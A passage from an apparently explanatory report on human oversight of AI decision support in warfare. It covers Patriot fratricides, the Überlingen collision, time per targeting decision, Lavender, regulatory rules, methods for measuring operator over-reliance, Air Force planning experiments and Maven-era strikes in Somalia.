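The standby rule had in effect turned a veto into an approval, but the order that now gave approval sounded like an order to prepare. An interface should make the act that releases a missile look and sound different from every other act, and show its consequence, for example "Making this launcher ready will fire at track 12."

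*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement would have seemed to confirm this, though the same interference may have misled all of them. Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley considers that unfair, because the crews in both shootings did what the Army had trained them to do.

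The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also judged Patriot a substantial success as a missile defence. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. Those two made up 18% of its 11 engagements. As with the flagged tracks, when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a tiny error rate makes many of the alarms false.

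The board thought the largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not these conditions. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. Operators with more control also have to spend more time watching the system. A general quoted by Hawley described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

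### The collision over Überlingen

In July 2002, the crew of a Russian airliner made the opposite mistake by following a person instead of a machine. Their Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing were flying at the same height over southern Germany at night. A single controller in Zurich was working at two positions, and maintenance had disabled part of his conflict warning and his main telephone lines. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend.

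Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the conflict, but the crew kept following the controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions. Both aircraft descended and collided over Überlingen 36 seconds after those instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

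Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The same kind of conflict between TCAS and a controller had nearly caused a collision between two Japanese airliners in 2001. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures so that pilots must follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who knows that a crew is following TCAS must not try to change that aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

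This rule doesn't imply that the Patriot crew were right to trust their system. A needless climb does little harm beyond wasting some fuel, whereas a needless missile launch can kill people. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless climb, then under the earlier threshold formula pilots should obey whenever the chance of a collision exceeds about 1 in 10,000. The two aircraft's TCAS units also coordinate by radio to choose opposite directions, so the manoeuvre can fail if one crew follows its own judgement instead. A Patriot crew that pauses to think does not interfere with anyone else's escape, though it might die if the incoming missile is real.

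### How long each target gets

Planners choosing targets on the ground usually have more than a minute. The average time available is

minutes per review = (reviewers × hours × 60) / (targets × reviews per target)

On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck about 1,000 targets in 24 hours. An article in War on the Rocks calculates that this leaves about 86 seconds per decision, which is correct if one commander must approve every target in turn. If, for illustration, 20 reviewers work in parallel, each target gets 28.8 minutes. If every target needs two reviewers, each review gets 14.4 minutes. If the reviewers also work 12-hour shifts, so that only ten are on duty at a time, each review gets 7.2 minutes.

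Operators need some of the time left to decide to understand the recommendation. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) count advice that an operator can't understand in time as a failure in its own right. They warn that the operator may ignore it or follow it without understanding it.

Faster software could give reviewers more time, depending on how commanders use the minutes it saves. Speaking for the Pentagon, Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in May that wider use of the department's AI tools had reduced the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region. Suppose staff spend 20 of the 28.8 minutes assembling information about a target and 8.8 judging it. If software cuts the assembly to five minutes, they have 23.8 minutes to judge each target. Commanders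 could instead double the number of targets to 2,000 and still leave 9.4 minutes for each judgement. At 3,000 targets, only 4.6 minutes remain.

Vetting targets before a war changes the calculation much more. Suppose staff have already examined 900 of the 1,000 targets at leisure, and need only ten minutes each to check that nothing has changed. Those checks take 150 of the 480 staff-hours available on the day, leaving 330 hours, or 3.3 for each of the 100 new targets. Skipping the checks would raise this to 4.8 hours, but would omit the kind of up-to-date check that the school in Minab needed.

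### Twenty seconds per person

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that in the first weeks of the war, an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a person before approving an air strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites the investigation's finding that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for a system that was wrong up to 10% of the time.

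If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. If most of them were men, checking that the target was male would have missed most of the errors.

The number of people on the list did not make 20-second decisions necessary. Twenty officers working round the clock could have given all 37,000 people 20 minutes each in about 26 days. Some suspects might have moved or attacked in the meantime, but an army can review a list faster by assigning more officers, while extra officers would not give it more time to respond to an incoming missile.

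The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently to check that it met the definitions in international law and in the military's own directives. The officers' account rests on anonymous testimony, and the military's statement describes what analysts were supposed to do, so neither establishes how long the checks took. If the system recorded when each officer opened and approved a file, those records could show the time spent.

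### The dispute over human review at machine speed

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants Congress to require a human operator to approve each target, with enough time and information for genuine judgement. The House sponsors of a bill on human oversight hold a similar view. One of them, Don Beyer, said no machine should have the power to decide on its own to kill a person, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

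A real guarantee of time to review each target would limit the pace of a campaign. At an hour per target, 20 reviewers on duty around the clock could get through only 480 targets a day. To keep the guarantee, the military could hire more reviewers, vet more targets in advance or strike fewer.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that supervision by veto turns into rubber-stamping when machines outpace the people watching them. According to the officers, though, Lavender required approval and still produced rubber-stamping. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece about Ukraine, warns that approval can become a formality once there are more targets than any operator can review. The time and information ARI demands therefore matter more than the approval requirement itself, and are also harder to write into law.

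Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, but nobody from the Pentagon who could have put the case for speed.

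Keating, writing in October, extends the criticism to the information people receive before they decide. His example is the false report about the Chinese ship, in which an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo. That is a good reason not to treat the final approval as the only safeguard. But officials discovered the error before anyone boarded the ship, and sending a boarding party takes far longer than firing a missile, so the case also gives some support to slowing down.

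The War on the Rocks article argues instead that militaries can't keep their present form of review at this tempo and should redesign it. Allied governments would agree in advance which judgements must stay human, and AI would help check recommendations, for example by testing each one against legal, ethical and strategic criteria.

Überlingen is the best evidence for moving judgement earlier. The pilots had 36 seconds to resolve a conflict between two instructions, while the officials who later wrote the rule for such conflicts had months. The Tornado shows the danger of deciding in advance, because the people who set the classification criteria got them wrong. An early mistake applies to every case until somebody finds it, but it is also easier to find. Before the war began, testers could have run the criteria against recordings of friendly aircraft landing in Kuwait.

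Some judgements can't be made early. The same article describes a hypothetical chance to kill an enemy commander who is secretly discussing a ceasefire and is about to move. A lawyer can say whether the strike would be lawful, but someone still has to decide whether it is worth wrecking the talks, and whoever set the limits months earlier could hardly have anticipated them. A second AI program used as a check will probably accept the same outdated label if it reads the same target database, so it needs sources of its own.

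Others want machines to act without waiting for a person in narrow defensive cases. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May that a planned space-based interceptor might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Semafor reports that British defence officials are considering going well beyond defensive cases by dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets. One argued that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

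The case for automatic action is strongest where delay is harmful and mistakes are easy to undo. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, another opinion piece, proposes starting with cyber defence. It cites an industry tracker that puts the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack at a year in about 2021 and under a day in 2026. If a program wrongly disconnects a server, staff can usually reconnect it, but if an interceptor destroys a rocket carrying a satellite because the launch looked like an attack, the loss can't be reversed.

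In 2003 Patriot was already limited to defending against ballistic missiles and protecting itself from anti-radiation missiles, but it still killed three allied airmen. A safe limit on automatic fire would have to depend on what else is in the sky as well as the type of threat. One such limit would allow automatic fire only when a different kind of sensor had also detected the missile. That might have saved the F/A-18 pilot, because interference on a Patriot radar would probably not have created the same false track on, for example, a warning satellite. But the Defense Science Board found that American air defence systems lacked the communication links and software to match tracks in this way, so in 2003 the rule might also have stopped Patriot from firing at real missiles.

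## What the rules require of the interface and how to test it

Governments have begun to write rules about what a person needs to see and understand before acting on machine advice, but the most detailed rules mostly leave out military software. The rules depend on words such as "appropriate" and "understandable". To find out whether a display meets such a standard, somebody has to show trained people some wrong advice on it and count how often they notice.

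### The American directive on weapons

Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate clause requires that trained operators be able to readily understand the interface, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for turning functions on and off. According to the department's summary of the directive, a weapon must also have performed suitably under realistic conditions.

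The clause on status addresses a known danger, since confusion over automatic mode may have led a Patriot battery to shoot down the American F/A-18. But the directive sets no numerical thresholds for its interface requirements, and a display that a crew understands when there are few tracks may confuse them when there are forty.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The display inside a missile battery is part of a weapon, so the interface clause applies to it. A separate planning program such as Maven is presumably excluded, although a wrong label there can lead to as many deaths.

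A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same gap. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that in November 2026 UN delegates were deciding whether to open negotiations, using a definition that covers only systems that both select and strike a target.

In June 2026 the president ordered an update of the directive, with a deadline in early September. That deadline has passed, so it is worth checking that the 2023 wording still applies before relying on it.

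### Britain's policy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) covers decision support explicitly. Its examples include software that identifies objects in surveillance images and software that develops courses of action. It also has several requirements that bear directly on what people see:

- Projects must clearly identify digital systems that contain AI.
- Documents and images must state if their authors used AI to produce them.
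- Where AI advises an operator, the project should identify other sources of information and their provenance.
- Teams must define the conditions in which the AI will operate and tell operators what they are.
- Teams must involve users in testing, including after somebody retrains the AI.

If a British analyst had written the false report about the Chinese ship, the second requirement would have obliged her to mention the chatbot. However, the policy exempts common office tools when their output is low-risk. A report that sends armed personnel towards a ship is not low-risk, but an analyst who asks a chatbot about a cargo manifest may not yet know what others will do with the answer.

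The requirement on other sources is weaker, because the policy uses "should" there instead of "must". Projects can also depart from requirements they cannot meet, as long as they assess and manage the added risk.

The ministry accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual output of a machine-learning system, and relies on testing instead. It wants training to include unusual cases that put the crew and the machine under stress, so that users learn when to trust the system. Projects must also write human-factors requirements with "acceptance criteria", the results a system must achieve before the ministry accepts it. This may be the most useful clause for interface design because a team could set a maximum rate of over-reliance as one of the criteria, though Part 1 does not require it to.

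A ministry handbook that expands on the policy encourages people with operational as well as technical experience to take part in testing, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. By July 2025 the ministry had not publicly released Part 2 of *JSP 936*, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, so outsiders can't tell whether it sets numerical targets. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, but that wording doesn't give a numerical target.

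### European rules for civil systems

The EU's AI Act has a more detailed rule on human oversight, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 requires civil systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

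Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is probably a weak defence, since an AI literacy course did not fully protect the physicians described earlier from faulty suggestions.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Separate verification matters because a second opinion adds little unless it is independent.

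The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Aviation guidance covers display design in more detail. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that teams with one. It divides teaming into "cooperation", where the system works on a task the person has assigned, and "collaboration", where the person and the system work on a problem together and can change who does what. These distinctions are more useful than calling every system a teammate, because a developer has to specify how the work is divided before deciding what the display needs to show.

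EASA also wants developers to match an explanation's detail to the user's task and expertise, time it according to the urgency of the situation, and let users ask for more. An arrow showing that an aircraft is climbing, with the full altitude history one click away, would fit these aims well. The concept paper is non-binding guidance, though EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

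### Whether a clinician can check the advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the rule that comes closest to requiring a real human check. Under a 2016 law, decision support software for clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the developer intends clinicians to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images fail another criterion, so mammography software is regulated as a device even if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

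FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends ways to meet the fourth criterion. The software or its labelling should identify the intended patients and the inputs, describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the method, and report the test results. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values. The most important information should come first, because too much detail can also prevent a proper review.

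Urgent software does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the advice. For example, a program that uses ordinary medical records to predict a patient's future risk of heart trouble may be exempt from device regulation, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is not. The guidance also warns that automation bias gets worse when people must act quickly.

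The FDA treats a shortage of time as a reason to regulate the software itself, because users cannot be relied on to catch its mistakes. By this reasoning, an air defence officer with ninety seconds to check a "hostile" label could not count as an independent reviewer. The FDA's approach seems right for weapons too, although a medical regulator's definition of "urgent" would cover almost everything an air defence battery does.

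The FDA revised this guidance twice in January 2026. According to National Law Review, it removed most of the language that had made software for urgent decisions fail the third criterion automatically, and now considers urgency and the level of automation under the fourth. It also does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Developers therefore have one less reason to add options that nobody would choose.

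The FDA still listed the guidance as final in September 2026, but it is not binding. Its main weakness is that the legal test concerns what the developer intends. Developers "may need" to test usability in some cases, but software can qualify without anyone measuring how often clinicians notice bad advice.

### From a requirement to a test

A project team can check most of these requirements by giving people a task they will either complete or fail:

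| Requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Operators understand the display and see the system's status (US directive) | Freeze the screen during an exercise and ask what will happen if nobody acts |
| A product states that its author used AI (JSP 936) | Give readers finished reports and ask which conclusions came from a machine |
| The overseer can override or stop the system (AI Act) | Introduce a fault while the operator is busy and time her response |
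| The clinician can review the basis for advice (FDA) | Corrupt one input and count how many clinicians notice in the time they normally have |

The team should set the pass mark before the test, or it will be tempted to call any result "appropriate". Even a crew that passes all four might follow wrong advice in ordinary work, so the team also needs to measure reliance.

### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

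Suppose testers replay 400 recorded tracks after establishing what each aircraft was. The program labels each one hostile or harmless, and the operators follow the label or reject it:

| | Followed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program right | 342 | 18 | 360 |
| Program wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The two basic rates are

over-reliance = wrong labels followed / all wrong labels = 24/40 = 60%

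under-reliance = right labels rejected / all right labels = 18/360 = 5%

There are only two possible labels, so rejecting a wrong one gives the right answer. The operators and the program together are therefore right on 358 tracks, or 89.5%. A crew that followed every label without checking it would be right on 90%. Testers who measured only accuracy would prefer that crew, even though its over-reliance is 100% and it is useless as a safeguard.

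A log of how often operators agree with the program also doesn't show whether they catch its errors. This crew agreed with it on 92% of tracks, but a crew that rejected 34 correct labels and accepted every wrong one would have the same agreement rate.

The 60% also includes mistakes the operators would have made without the program. To separate these, testers can ask for an answer before showing each label. The results might be:

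| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right at first | 288 | 28 |
| Still right after seeing the label | 288 | 16 |
| Operator wrong at first | 72 | 12 |
| Right after seeing the label | 54 | 0 |

Wrong labels led operators to change 12 of the 28 right answers that could have been affected (43%). In the other 12 cases where operators followed a wrong label, it matched their own mistake.

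A right label could help only on the 72 tracks where the operator had been wrong. She ignored it on 18 of them, so her under-reliance rate is 25% rather than the earlier 5%. The choice of denominator can also mislead in the other direction, as it probably did in the West Point comparison.

Asking operators for a first answer before they see the label changes how they work, as the experiments on timing showed. If the label will appear immediately in service, testers should use two groups. One group sees half the tracks with labels and half without, and the other sees the reverse. This shows how much the labels raise or lower average accuracy, but not which operator changed her mind about which track.

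Testers should also report over-reliance separately for the two kinds of wrong label. Suppose that 30 of the 40 errors were harmless aircraft labelled hostile and ten were hostile aircraft labelled harmless. If the operators followed 22 of the first kind and two of the second, the combined rate would still be 60%, but their over-reliance would be 73% for errors that could bring down an airliner and 20% for errors that could let an attacker through.

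With only 40 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% runs from about 45% to 74%, so this test could easily fail to distinguish a good display from a mediocre one. If the program were right 98% of the time, testers would need 2,000 tracks to collect even 40 errors.

### Planting errors

Testers can get more errors by planting their own, called seeded errors. They change the label on some recorded tracks, mix those tracks with the others, and count how many wrong labels the operators catch. Airport security managers do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags.

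A perfect score proves less than it seems to. If a crew misses a share m of wrong labels, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it catches 300 in a row is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. The highest miss rate that still fits a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so m ≈ 0.01

A crew that caught all 300 planted errors could therefore still be missing about 1% of wrong labels. In the earlier example, the program wrongly flagged 490 harmless aircraft among 10,000 tracks, so a 1% miss rate would mean the crew confirmed about five of them as hostile. A single miss among the 300 would raise the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the crew would have to catch about 3,000 planted errors without missing one.

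The 1% limit also applies only to the crew as a whole. If ten operators each checked 30 of the planted errors, the limit for any one of them would be about 9.5%, because a careless operator could do well on so few by luck.

A larger problem is that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Suppose operators catch 99% of obvious errors and 40% of subtle ones. If 90% of the planted errors are obvious, the operators will catch 93% of them. If only 30% of the program's real errors are obvious, they will catch just 58% of those. Planting thousands more obvious errors would make the testers more confident in an estimate that is too high.

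Errors that a program has made are better test material than labels changed at random. A good test could replay the track of the British Tornado that Patriot mistook for a missile. But operators may recognise famous cases, and recordings of past errors can't include failures nobody has seen yet.

If testers plant a wrong label on every tenth track, operators will soon learn to check them all, but if only every hundredth label is wrong, they may stop checking. Planting 300 errors at the lower rate requires 30,000 tracks. A unit could spread these over a year of training sessions, which would also give operators the feedback they need to learn when to overrule the program.

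Planting errors in live operations is riskier. Nobody should put a false "hostile" label on a working weapon's display unless something else reliably prevents the weapon from firing. A planted claim in an intelligence system could spread to other databases, as the chatbot's claim about the ship's cargo spread to commanders. Operators who know about the tests might also dismiss a real warning as a test. A simulator avoids these dangers, but the people using it know that nobody will die if they are wrong.

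### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH, short for "Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming". The best-known results compare people with machines rather than measuring how well they work together.

The Air Force claimed that in the first experiment AI made planning seven times as fast, with no more mistakes than people made. In the second, human staff and AI tools had to find ways to attack a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that the staff produced three options in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. The AI tools therefore produced roughly 400 times as many options per minute.

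Some of the machine's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who described the results, did not say how many, but he said the faults were subtle, such as failing to account for which sensor suits the weather. The software teams had only two weeks to build their tools, and Claude expected later versions to make fewer mistakes. He also thought people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

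That check would take up much of the time saved. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan for the wrong sensor or a similar fault, checking ten takes her 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three. A display that offered the three most different plans might save more time than one that offered ten, though it would score worse on options per minute.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, tools from six companies competed against military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. People took about 19 minutes, and the tools were up to 90% faster. The experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, said his team saw no hallucinations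 (invented facts).

Ohlund also gave several reasons for caution. The Air Force had designed the problems to be complex and unfamiliar, and most of the participants had trained for air operations, not for protecting a drifting warship or investigating a strange radio signal. One had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants worked under deliberate stress, without the classified networks and data they normally used. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but the people forgot some of what they had read.

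The company behind the best tool had prepared those documents for its software by adjusting every spreadsheet and rewriting the text. The 97% is therefore partly a result of human help that the planners did not get. In a real operation, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the information changed. None of the six tools was ready for operational use, and generating options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan.

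Choosing the best of six tools by score also tends to overstate how well that tool performs. If every tool produced viable plans 85% of the time and evaluators judged 30 plans from each, the best score would average about 93% through luck alone. Luck can't explain a gap as large as 97% to 48%, but it is a reason to test the winner again on new problems before buying it. A buyer would also want the other five tools' scores.

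Above all, the 97% score is for the machine alone. It doesn't show how good the plans would be after a planner had chosen, changed or rejected them, which is what matters if people will make the decision. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said the AI gave her team "a solid starting point to build from", which is encouraging but not a measurement.

To measure joint performance, the Air Force would need to give comparable problems to planners alone, the tool alone, and planners using the tool. Evaluators should not know who or what wrote each plan. Some of the machine's plans should contain planted faults, and the second experiment has already produced realistic examples.

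In such a test, planners might improve on the machine's output more than people do when they check labels on radar tracks. Suppose the tool writes 100 plans and 97 are viable. If the planners catch two of the three faulty ones but also reject a tenth of the viable ones, they approve about 87 good plans and one bad one. The share of usable plans rises from 97% to almost 99%. Rejecting a good plan does very little harm when the machine can write another in a second, unlike rejecting a correct label on a track, which could lead to deaths.

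Planners need to see the options as proposals that may contain errors. Even if each plan has a 97% chance of working, a list of ten has about a 26% chance of including at least one that would fail, assuming the faults are independent.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Simulators can't establish whether decision support reduces harm in war. One of the few attempts to find out is Shabibi's November 2026 analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. He compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Project Maven's image-recognition software reportedly arrived there. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, and the last row follows from them:

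| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly nine in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but a change of that size could be due to chance.

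The comparison can't show that Maven caused any of this. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, the retired general who led American special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

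Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the harm from each. Monthly strike counts would help to separate their effects. If the rise began in the spring of 2017, the looser rules would be the more likely cause, since Maven was not yet in use. If it began only in 2018, Maven would be a more plausible cause, though the new rules might also have taken time to have an effect.

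It's also unknown which strikes used Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this. The analysis therefore compares periods rather than strikes with and without AI. Some early Maven models detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and occasionally under 10%, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the first models were trained on drone footage from there. But if crews found the software unreliable, they may have used it for only a few of the 153 strikes.

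The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the group grades a report of harm as "fair" when at least two credible sources support it and US forces probably acted nearby. An archived version of that page gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths over the whole campaign from incidents graded "fair" or better, while US forces had confirmed five. The new analysis counts at least 104 in four years, so it must use either weaker reports or updated records. If local journalists covered strikes more closely after 2017, the count could have risen even if the actual harm did not change.

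Palantir, which makes the current Maven system, told Shabibi that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. He found no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and that conclusion holds, but the same data provide no good evidence that it increased harm either. Maven could even have done both, depending on the measure. If software cut deaths per strike by a third and commanders doubled the number of strikes, total deaths would rise by a third. An evaluation therefore has to report both deaths per strike and total deaths.

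A case from Syria shows another difficulty in judging whether the machine was right. During the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat later said he and two friends had been driving home from work. He lost an arm and his friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

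If Barakat's account is true, Maven still correctly detected a vehicle on the road. A test that scored only whether Maven found vehicles would count this as a success and the commander as having followed good advice. Testers need to score the judgement that led to the attack, in this case whether the people in the vehicle were fighters.

Better field evidence would require a record of each strike that shows whether AI suggested the target, what the operator saw, how long she took to decide, whether she changed anything, and what investigators later found. If the military introduced a system in some units before others, researchers could compare units that were working under the same rules. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15% in the share of strikes that harm civilians, they would still need about 900 strikes with the system and 900 without it, whereas the Somalia analysis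 had 217 in total.
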